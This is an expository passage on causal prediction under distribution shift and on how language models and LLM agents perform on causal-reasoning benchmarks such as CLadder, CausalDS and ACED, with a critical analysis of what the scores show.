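A few labelled cases from the new setting can help in choosing a predictor. Kostin and colleagues developed a procedure that trains several candidate predictors on the old data and uses the new cases to discard the bad ones. In their example, four new cases were enough for the procedure to settle on a stable predictor when the shift was large, because large shifts are easy to detect. With medium shifts, four cases were too few for it to match the best stable predictor, but eight helped considerably. Kostin and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably benefit from the candidates when the differences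 between them are too small for the number of new cases.

### Rewriting text to break a correlation

If the training data don't come from settings that differ in the right way, people can create the variation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had workers edit film reviews to reverse their verdicts, and training on the edited reviews as well largely removed the effects of words such as "horror" and "romance" on the model's predictions.

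Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word "horror", 30 of them positive and 70 negative. Workers then rewrite each review to reverse its verdict but keep the word, which produces 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. The combined set has 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts whether a review is positive. A word like "dreadful" still predicts a negative review, because the workers remove it when they make a review positive.

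The method needs no causal graph, because the workers supply the causal knowledge when they decide what to change. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues later tested the workers' choices by randomly replacing words. They expected that replacing words in the passages the workers had edited would reduce accuracy both on similar reviews and on text from elsewhere. They expected replacing words in the other passages to give a relative improvement on text from elsewhere. The results largely matched these predictions, and the pattern was stronger than for passages picked out by heat maps.

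But the same arithmetic applies to every word the workers leave in place, including good evidence. Suppose workers always reverse a verdict by swapping adjectives and leave in any remark about walking out halfway through. The remark then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the model learns to ignore it. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* found this problem in two collections of rewritten text. The edited features were robust, but training on the rewrites could keep a model from learning other robust features and could strengthen some spurious correlations. Such data seem to help most when people make many different kinds of edit.

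### What a good score in a new setting shows

A predictor can do well in new settings without relying on causes. Effects of the target can also help, as symptoms help doctors diagnose a disease. In five of their tasks, Nastl and Hardt identified features that are probably effects of the target, such as the number of weeks a person worked last year when the target is unemployment. Adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks.

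A test in one new hospital checks only the differences between that hospital and the old ones. To infer anything about causes from robustness, one would need success across a much wider range of changes, chosen so that the rival explanations predict failure. (There is a theorem along these lines about agents that adapt to many different interventions.)

Relying on causes doesn't ensure robustness either. One of the 16 tasks is to predict whether a pupil will solve a problem in an online learning program. The skill that a problem requires, such as rounding, is a clear cause of success. Yet models did better in new schools when Nastl and Hardt removed the skill from the inputs. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* notes that the mix of skills differed a lot between the training schools and the test schools, but the result remains unexplained.

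An older case shows how using a predictor can change the rule for Y. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping to identify those who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. In those hospitals, asthma did lower the risk of death, through the treatment it led to. A predictor that used this effect could have passed a test in any hospital with the same policy, but following it would have meant sending asthmatic patients home, where they would not get that treatment.

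## Language models answering causal questions

The story of the asthma patients is well known in machine learning, so a language model asked why they died less often will probably give the right explanation. The model may be repeating the explanation from its training text or working it out from facts in the question, such as where the hospitals sent these patients.

*Recall* is useful, and doctors rely on it, but it doesn't help with a system nobody has written about or a familiar one that has changed. Those cases need *derivation*, which means working out the answer from a causal graph and some facts. A test can't separate the two if they lead to the same answer. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% at judging whether one thing causes another when the question agreed with common knowledge.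 Recall and derivation would both produce that result.

Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about whether large language models reason causally. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues saw the models' strong benchmark results as a new frontier for causal research. Matej Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots", arguing that a language model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can repeat the fact without reasoning over any causal model. The benchmarks of the time couldn't settle the dispute, because a model could answer a question about smoking correctly from its wording alone, without any causal reasoning.

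### How CLadder makes a question

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates questions meant to require derivation. Its program picks a causal graph, a type of question, a set of probabilities, and a story that names the variables. It turns these into English and computes the correct answer, which is always yes or no. The ten types of question cover all three of Pearl's levels. The program can produce new questions at any time, so a model can't have memorised them.

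Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, print one of its questions, which gives four probabilities:

| | Low cholesterol | Has a sister |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not assigned the drug treatment | 71% | 48% |
| Patients assigned the drug treatment | 76% | 8% |

Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? (Some of CLadder's stories are deliberately absurd, so that common sense is no help.)

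In the graph behind questions of this form, the treatment affects whether a patient has a sister, which affects cholesterol. An unobserved confounder influences both having a sister and cholesterol. The treatment is an *instrument*, meaning that it changes the supposed cause, shares no confounder with the outcome, and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Here it lowers the share of patients with a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5. The effect of having a sister is therefore

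(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. Someone who compared only the first two probabilities, 76% and 71%, would answer yes.

The average effect isn't identifiable without an assumption that the graph doesn't supply, for instance that having a sister changes the probability by the same amount whatever the value of the hidden confounder.

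### Questions that a simple classifier can answer

Clarke and colleagues report that researchers have cited CLadder more than 380 times and used its questions in over 20 other evaluations, and that some have drawn stronger conclusions from the scores than Jin and colleagues did. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions to find out what a high score means.

They first trained a *random forest*, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, on crude features of each question. These included its length, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained words such as "increase" or "through". The forest never received the causal graph as a graph. Its overall accuracy, the 87% mentioned earlier, hides large differences between types of question:

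| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering directly | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

Many questions about average effects give the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment increases it. Comparing the two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease nearly always gives the right answer.

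*Collider bias* is the false correlation that arises from selecting cases by a common effect, as in the earlier example of the two coins. In CLadder's questions about it, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect". The program that generates the questions includes a correlation in the text but never uses it to compute the answer.

Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64%, and whose earlier training had probably included little or no CLadder data. All four, including one with only 3 billion parameters, scored above 80% after 2,000 labelled examples and above 94% after 16,000. CLadder data has been public since 2023, with many copies online, so commercial models may have had similar training.

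The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first probability, the second, or all of them made the calculation impossible, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% they would get by guessing.

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ran each altered question 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model always answered one question correctly in its original form, but almost always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question with different variable names, but deleting any one of several tokens raised that to nearly 100%.

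### Shortcut or sensible default?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely relying on superficial patterns learned from CLadder data. Their evidence shows that a high score isn't enough to establish formal causal reasoning, but it gives weaker support to their conclusion about how the models get their answers.

Comparing the two probabilities given in a question is often the correct way to answer it. Another question that Yu and Zhou print gives the probability that an alarm rings as 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and asks whether drinking coffee increases it. If nothing confounds coffee drinking and the alarm, then P(alarm | do(coffee)) = P(alarm | coffee), and an expert would also just compare 66% with 42%. The fact that a random forest can learn this comparison shows that the question is easy, but not that a language model reached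 the answer the same way.

The small effect of deleting the graph has a similar explanation. A reader who gets only the two coffee probabilities will naturally assume there is no confounder, since the question would be unanswerable otherwise. The four numbers in the cholesterol question suggest an instrument to anyone who has seen one before. If a model assumes the usual graph for the numbers it receives, it will usually be right. That assumption is a guess, and strictly the model should answer that it can't tell, but CLadder accepts only yes or no.

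When the probabilities are missing, 50% may not be the right baseline. Collider-bias questions can still be answered, because someone who understands collider bias would ignore the correlation anyway. So can questions about the effect of one variable on another when the graph shows that both only influence a third, because the effect is zero whatever the numbers are. In many other questions, a model can use recall to guess the direction of the effect from the story. This is reasonable to try without the numbers, and it doesn't mean the model was guessing when it had them.

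The table also contains some evidence against the idea that models learned the generator's patterns. The collider-bias pattern is the easiest, and the forest learned it perfectly. If GPT-5.5 had picked up CLadder's shortcuts in training, it should do best on these questions, but it scored only 57% when answering directly. GPT-5.2 scored 59% even with reasoning. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the forest's accuracy was about chance, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 70% to 94% when it could reason first. Earlier exposure to CLadder may have contributed to both scores, but it doesn't easily explain why reasoning first helps so much.

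The effect of deleting single tokens is harder to explain away, because no sensible method depends on "hard" in "hard-working". However, Clarke and colleagues label the model "GPT-5.2", which elsewhere is their name for the version without reasoning. That version answered 75% of questions of this type correctly, while the version with reasoning answered 99%. The brittleness may therefore occur mostly when the model answers without reasoning.

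### The scores on CounterBench

If the models had learned a general method, it should also work on other tests, so Clarke and colleagues tested them on CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with made-up names such as "Ziklo". A typical question describes a chain in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and asks whether Y would occur without X. Half the correct answers are yes and half are no.

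Commercial models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning (50.3%), scored between 48.6% and 52.2% in Clarke and colleagues' tests, which is no better than chance. The random forest scored 79.1%.

These poor results are hard to reconcile with others. Chen and colleagues had tested much older models. GPT-4o scored 52.8% when it answered directly, close to the 52.2% that Clarke and colleagues found for it, but 75.8% with a prompt that made it write out the causal graph and the steps of the calculation. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.0% without a special prompt. Accuracy reached almost 90% with Chen and colleagues' own method, in which the model works through the consequences of the change and then checks them.

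GPT-5.5 with reasoning can presumably do at least as much as GPT-4o with a good prompt. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which might explain why models that answered directly scored low, but a model with reasoning can reason before it answers. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right on CLadder's own counterfactuals with fixed rules, which are a similar kind of problem.

One possibility is that the models gave the same answer to nearly every question. Chen and colleagues found this with several models, including GPT-4o mini, which scored exactly 50% on four of the five types of question. The wording of the questions could encourage it. CounterBench's rules are deterministic, so in a simple chain Y can't occur without X. But in ordinary English "X causes Y" allows for other causes of Y, and a model that read the questions that way might give the same answer each time. Accuracy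 alone can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

The forest's score is also puzzling, because the forest did no better than chance on CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules. Until somebody examines the individual answers, the CounterBench scores are poor evidence that current models can't do this kind of reasoning.

### Replacing the words with symbols

Yu and Zhou tested more directly whether models rely on familiar words. Their method, Caliper, replaces variable names with symbols, so that "smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂, but keeps the probabilities the same. A model that derives its answers should do equally well on both versions.

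Replacing the variable names in CLadder's questions about interventions lowered the average accuracy of nine large open models from 64.2% to 57.5%, and that of five smaller models from 61.8% to 54.2%. Yu and Zhou analysed the smaller models in more detail and found no such drop on questions about ordinary correlations. The drop was largest for topics on which people hold strong causal beliefs, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. Replacing names that were already nonsense made no difference on average.

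This is reasonable evidence that familiar words help these models when they have to answer immediately. But some of the rewritten questions are defective. In the coffee example, the facts still refer to people who "drink coffee", while the question asks whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance of the alarm. Nothing in the text connects X₂ with drinking. In another printed example, the question about freckles asks about the wrong symbol. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some mildly ungrammatical phrases, but these two changes affect the meaning. The result for nonsense names is also less informative than it seems, because the small models were close to guessing on those questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

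The drops were larger on two collections of everyday questions, CRASS and e-CARE. The nine large models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. But these questions come without a causal graph or probabilities, and Caliper replaces every noun in them. Once "glass" and "cushion" are symbols, for example, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell whether a glass would have broken if it had fallen on a cushion. The drop therefore shows that the models used the meaning of the nouns, as the questions require.

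Reasoning makes a model's answers depend less on the words in a question. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though it lost about 15 on each of the other two collections. Clarke and colleagues report a stronger result. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.1% of the questions right in a part of the original CLadder data that doesn't follow common sense, 95.2% in a part that contradicts it, and 94.7% on the newly generated questions. Recalling facts about smoking can't produce scores like these, although training on CLadder's published questions might have helped.

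Other researchers try to build tests that models can't pass by using shortcuts. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similar-looking questions that have different answers, so that a model relying on the wording will fail. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a collection called CausalT5K, in which the answer suggested by the correlation is always wrong. The paper infers that a model that answers correctly must be reasoning about interventions. That inference is too strong, because a model could get full marks on a yes-or-no test of this kind by always giving the opposite of the answer the correlation suggests. A fair test also needs cases like the coffee question, where the correlation suggests the right answer.

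### Questions from published research

The questions so far supply a graph or a short list of facts. Researchers usually have a spreadsheet and must decide how to estimate an effect from it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni et al., 2026) contains 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from published papers and textbooks. A model must choose a research design, specify every part of it, and estimate the effect. The benchmark scores the design and the estimate separately.

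GPT-5.3 chose the right general strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%. Some of its mistakes were clearly about causation. One study examined whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Family size and family culture could confound the comparison, so the study used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 missed the instrument and chose to adjust for recorded variables instead. In 42 of the 108 answers with a faulty specification, it left out adjustment variables that the reference answer required.

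Other mistakes are more debatable. Forty-four questions use a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. GPT-5.3 recognised this design 95.5% of the time, but in 28 cases it called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect" where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often use the model's label too, and accepting it would raise the share of fully correct specifications to at most 54%.

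In another 24 cases, all from one textbook dataset about home visits to infants, the model took an observational study for a randomised trial. The researchers suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. (The programme behind the data did begin as a randomised trial, so the model may also have remembered something true about the programme that didn't apply to the question.)

The estimates were better than the specifications. GPT-5.3's estimate lay inside the reference solution's confidence interval in 83% of cases and had the wrong sign in only about 1%, so a marker who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the faulty designs. But each question has only one reference design, and Sawarni and colleagues accept that others may be defensible. Some of the specifications that were marked wrong but led to good estimates may therefore be defensible too.

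Marking is harder still when a question has no single right answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100, but the score measures the quality of an explanation more than its truth. For half of the score, GPT-5.4 extracts causal links from an answer and checks that the answer states each one. This catches muddled explanations, but a false claim would pass if the answer stated it clearly. For the other half, GPT-5.4 marks the answer on things like whether it covers the main mechanisms.

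### Knowing when there is no answer

A test that accepts only yes or no, or only a number, rewards a model for answering even when the right response is that the answer can't be determined. Leaving out that option is a serious flaw, because data alone can't answer many causal questions. For example, if a hospital doesn't record which wards its patients stayed in, its data alone can't establish whether portable scanners spread pneumonia.

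*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) therefore includes questions where the correct response is to abstain. Its program generates a structural causal model, a story that describes its graph, and a table of data. The names come from real fields, but the system is new. The language model being tested can write and run code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. This is the same graph as in the cholesterol question, with the subsidy as the instrument.

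CLadder's answer key treats the effect in such a graph as known, but in CausalDS the right answer is that the average effect isn't identifiable. CausalReasoningBenchmark gives full marks for an estimate that applies only to the people whose behaviour the instrument changed. All three answers are defensible because they rest on different assumptions, but a model that gives the same answer on all three tests could fail two of them.

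Leban and colleagues tested twelve models, three times each. Nearly all of them could read the causal graph from the story, with 606 perfect results out of 612. They differed much more in recognising when a question had no answer. In the exam designed to resemble real research, several models correctly answered almost every answerable question but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The most common error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because of an instrumental variable.

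Some of these errors may come from the models' habits rather than from a failure to understand the graph. Analysts often use instruments, and they routinely add the assumption that makes the calculation work. Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92% of the time on another unidentifiable structure, which has no such familiar method. A model that adds the assumption without mentioning it still gives the user a false sense of certainty.

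A model could also do well on these questions by following a crude rule, such as abstaining whenever the story mentions an unmeasured confounder. The *front-door* structure exposes this. Here too an unmeasured factor influences both the cause and the outcome, but the cause works entirely through an intermediate step that the data record and the hidden factor doesn't touch. The effect is then identifiable, and a model that abstains is wrong. These are the pass rates on the harder of the two exams:

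| Model | Instrument (should abstain) | Front-door (should answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38% | 4% |

The front-door rates leave out questions that a model answered with a numerical estimate, which is scored separately, so they exaggerate how often the weaker models wrongly abstained. Even so, the results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are roughly what the crude rule would produce. GPT-6 Astra did well on both structures, which the rule can't explain.

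This is better evidence for claim A, that a model answers causal questions correctly, than a high score on CLadder. The systems are new, the correct response changes with the graph, and a model that always answers or always abstains will fail one of the two columns. But this evidence covers only questions in which the story describes the whole graph, including the unmeasured variables, which real data such as hospital records don't list.

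Estimating the size of an effect is a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on the hard exam but came fourth overall because its uncertainty ranges were poor when the data were noisy. The other models had the same weakness to varying degrees. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow.

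## Agents that must find causes by experiment

Someone investigating a real fault has no CausalDS-style story describing the causal graph, and must decide what to test. Researchers study how well a language model can do this by letting it run experiments on a simulated system. The model acts as an *agent*, meaning it chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses again.

A simulated system is a more precise test than a real one because its designers know the effect of every intervention, including those the agent never tried. They can compare the agent's recommendation with the best one available, whereas in a hospital nobody would know what a different recommendation would have achieved. The simulator also carries out each intervention exactly, so nobody can blame a bad result on the action having changed something else. The designers can also choose names that reveal nothing about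 what causes what, so that the agent cannot rely on recall.

### Repairing a greenhouse

In the ACED benchmark, Chen and colleagues give the agent a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Some controls are *levers*, which act on the cause of the loss. Others relieve only the symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The agent can record data from 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on 400 new units, and it is limited to 15 experiments. It then recommends a fix and explains what went wrong.

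In one greenhouse, the irrigation system delivers about 12 pulses of water a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Dead leaf tissue is a sign of the nutrient problem, whereas canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only through a hidden confounder, the planting batch. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield if the dose is too high.

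The score for a fix a is the share of the possible benefit that it recovers:

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(nothing)) / (U(best) − U(nothing)))

U is the expected value of the system's true objective, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. Raising irrigation to 25.6 pulses increases a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If 1,040 is the best possible yield, a fix that reaches 1,000 recovers 310/350 of the benefit, so B is about 0.89 and the fix narrowly fails.

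The agent's causal account must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the decoys (here canopy temperature and soil moisture), and give the direction of each lever's effect. The average score for these three parts must be at least 0.8. With one lever and two decoys, an agent that misses one decoy and gets everything else right scores (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83 and passes. If it also lists a signal that isn't a decoy, its decoy score drops to a third and its average to 0.78, so it fails. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the account pass.

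Averaged over three runs on 54 systems, the acceptance rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model tested stayed below 4%.

Many models did much better when the question named the comparison to make. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of such questions correctly in at least one set-up. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but scored between 62% and 94% on these questions, depending on the set-up, perhaps partly because this test allowed only four turns. So a model's repair score and its score on these questions don't predict each other well.

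### Nine ways to be misled

Each system has one of nine causal structures, and each structure defeats a different fix that correlations might suggest. These are the percentages of systems that the three leading models fixed, whether or not they explained the fault correctly:

| Structure | What a working fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument only | Finding the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 83 | 61 | 65 |
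| Surrogate trap | Ignoring a control that improves only the reported outcome | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | Finding a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Confounded chain | Changing an upstream setting and ignoring a misleading correlate | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Synergy pair | Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Selection | Comparing interventions, because the records are a biased sample | 56 | 50 | 58 |
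| Confounded reversal | Moving a control the opposite way from what the correlation suggests | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Competing causes | Fixing two independent causes | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden subtype | Treating one subgroup differently, and fixing a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The Opus figures come from a larger set of 540 systems. For the other two models, each figure covers only 18 attempts, so 6% is one success.

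The GPT-6 models solved half or more of the synergy pairs, so a general inability to combine controls probably doesn't explain their failure on competing causes. Changing one control in a synergy pair brings little reward, which may keep an agent looking. Fixing one of two independent causes brings a real improvement, so the agent may stop there. If the causes matter equally, that fix recovers only about half of the benefit and fails.

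The result for hidden subtypes is weaker evidence about subgroups than it seems, because those systems also have a second cause. Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right subgroup policy in three attempts but left out the fix for the other cause each time.

### Where the investigations stop

Since the simulator can grade any combination of controls, Chen and colleagues could check every experiment as if it were the final answer. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested a true lever on its own, in the direction that helps, in almost 90% of systems. But they ran a working fix in only about half. When they didn't, they usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Opus 5.5 stopped earlier, testing a true lever on its own in 59% of systems and in the helpful direction in only 44%.

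Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Making that recommendation doesn't require much causal inference, because the experiment has already shown that the fix works. Explaining the fault was harder, and agents did so correctly for only 55% of the working fixes.

A simple script found fixes about as well as the models. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions, then searched for the best dose of one or two of them. It fixed 52.8% of the 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5, and came close to GPT-6 Astra on the smaller set. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory and not having to write its requests in English. But it fixed none of the systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and was poor at stating the mechanism.

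A high repair rate is weak evidence of sophisticated causal reasoning, because an agent can use correlations to choose what to test and then rely on the tests to eliminate most of the bad candidates. The causal account is harder to produce this way, so acceptance is the more informative score.

### Memory, budget or causal inference?

An ACED agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes, though it can run code on earlier data. When Chen and colleagues provided the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Opus 5.5 fixed more systems but correctly explained few more. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate didn't change.

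When Opus 5.5 was allowed 30 experiments instead of 15, its acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30%. However, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs under identical conditions, so a difference of this size on 54 systems could be partly luck. Chen and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them using simpler systems. The agent has to find the *direct* causes of an outcome Y among variables with random names. Suppose A affects B and B affects Y. Changing A changes Y, but not if the agent holds B fixed, so A isn't a direct cause. Finding this out takes a *controlled experiment*, which varies one candidate and holds the others fixed. Each observation or experiment uses part of the agent's budget.

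Across 3,779 attempts by 13 models, Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of the errors to the choice of experiments and few to the interpretation of results. Their counting method exaggerates the 94.5% figure. It assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so an agent that never tested a variable can't also count as having misread the evidence about it. It also treats a variable as untested if the agent examined it only by analysing observations.

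A more direct comparison supplied Claude Sonnet 4.6 with experimental data. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it had a controlled experiment on every candidate, but in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free. The second set of data was accurate but measured total effects rather than direct ones, and the model could have run further experiments. So besides its weakness in choosing experiments, the model sometimes failed to notice that its data did not measure direct effects.

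In one study, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 78% when it had 125 times the budget, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. It tested more variables and seldom held the others fixed. Limiting how much data the agent could buy at once was more effective at getting it to run controlled experiments. The share of attempts with one rose from 22% to 73%, and the success rate rose from 21% to 64%.

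A written five-step procedure also led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, and they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments unprompted, scored 100%. That is a strong result, but the systems being investigated have no hidden variables and follow linear rules. A standard statistical procedure that tests each candidate cause in turn succeeded in 299 of 300 trials with the same default budget.

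Older models look much weaker on tasks like these. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, scored how accurately agents recovered the arrows of a hidden graph. A classical algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%, while a random graph scored 23.6%. Deb and colleagues present these figures mainly to calibrate the benchmark, because random guessing does so well on it.

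Some agents also stop experimenting too soon. In the simulated laboratory of *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents left about half of the experiments unused in both successful and failed attempts. The failed attempts usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against those data raised accuracy on small systems from 48% to 60%.

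### Rules that must predict new interventions

CausaLab also shows that an agent can make good predictions without knowing most of the causal graph. The agent learns about one crystal and then predicts the frequency of another that follows the same rules. When GPT-5.2 could only observe, it predicted correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the graph's arrows. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its score for the arrows rose to 0.80.

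The agent needs only the rule for frequency, because it can see every other property of the second crystal. It would need the rest of the graph if somebody intervened on the crystal and the agent had to work out how the other properties would change.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests for that wider knowledge by asking for a complete set of rules for a system of six to ten yes-or-no variables. The model receives tables of data, many of them from interventions, and must write a rule for every variable that has causes in the system, such as "X4 = X1 and not X2". A program then runs these rules under eight sets of conditions that the model hasn't seen. The wording of a rule doesn't matter if it gives the right results.

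In one version, the model is told the order of the variables, so it knows that a later variable can't cause an earlier one. In another version the order is hidden. For the same 100 systems, the results were:

| Model | Fits all the data, order known | Fits all the data, order hidden | Also predicts all new conditions, order known | Also predicts all new conditions, order hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
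| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 28% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 11% | 29% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 fitted the data about equally well whether or not the order was hidden, but its rules held up less often under new conditions when it was hidden. The other two models had trouble finding rules that fitted the data at all.

A wrong prediction may not mean that the model reasoned badly, because different sets of rules can fit the same data. On a larger set of systems with hidden order, a search program found rules that fitted all the data for 90% of the systems, but only about 60% of those sets of rules also predicted every new condition. Batzoglou therefore added experiments until several kinds of search could find no rival rules that fitted the data. After that, whenever the language models' rules fitted the data, they also predicted every new condition. But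 the models still found such rules less often when the order was hidden (43% against 53% for GPT-5.4, and 30% against 46% for Opus 4.6).

These results qualify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that choosing experiments is the main difficulty. In their comparison, each controlled experiment was enough to settle one candidate. Batzoglou's ReplaySCM supplies the experiments, but the model has to combine them, and models from early 2026 often failed to. Those models had to work without code, though, and an agent that could write its own search program might do much better.

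### Seeing an effect where there is none

If 40 of 100 patients recover after taking a pill, and 40 of 100 recover without it, the figures are no evidence that the pill works. Psychologists have found that people who see such cases one at a time often conclude that it does, an error known as the *illusion of causality*.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which the treated and untreated recovered at equal rates, and asked them to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so only about a fifth of the time.

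Some lists concerned established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, for which a high rating is sensible whatever the list contains. These lists can't explain the overall result, because the ratings were no lower for invented diseases and medicines. A short list can't rule out a small effect, but that possibility hardly justifies an average rating of 76.

It is unclear whether these models are more biased than people. Carro and colleagues did not test people, and they consider the methods of existing human studies too different from their own for a fair comparison. They do cite a 2024 study by Keshmirian and colleagues in which models showed some of the same biases as people when judging causal strength.

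Carro and colleagues suggest that the models they tested repeat causal language without understanding it. But people fall for the illusion too, and we don't conclude from this that they have no understanding of causes. The three models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't prompt them to reason step by step, so the scores may be weak evidence about current models.

### Learning to experiment by watching

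Language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such a model could still learn to experiment without practice, if its training data show a good strategy and it can intervene when it is given a new system.

Researchers trained a small network to imitate an expert on systems with five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E. The network still discovered this link by experiment and used it to achieve close to the best possible reward.

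A cruder strategy would have earned some reward too, for instance repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four strategies of this kind, two of them based on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert strategy more closely than any of them. (This is evidence about its behaviour, and doesn't by itself show what causal model, if any, the network contains.)

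In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen in training. A language model with 70 billion parameters could also apply experimental strategies to new cases after reading a few examples with explanations.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The network was passive in training, but its data were not purely observational, because they recorded the expert's interventions and the results. The network also ran its own experiments in the test, and follow-up work found that observing the new system was not enough. Text is not purely observational either, because people write about experiments as well as things they have merely seen.

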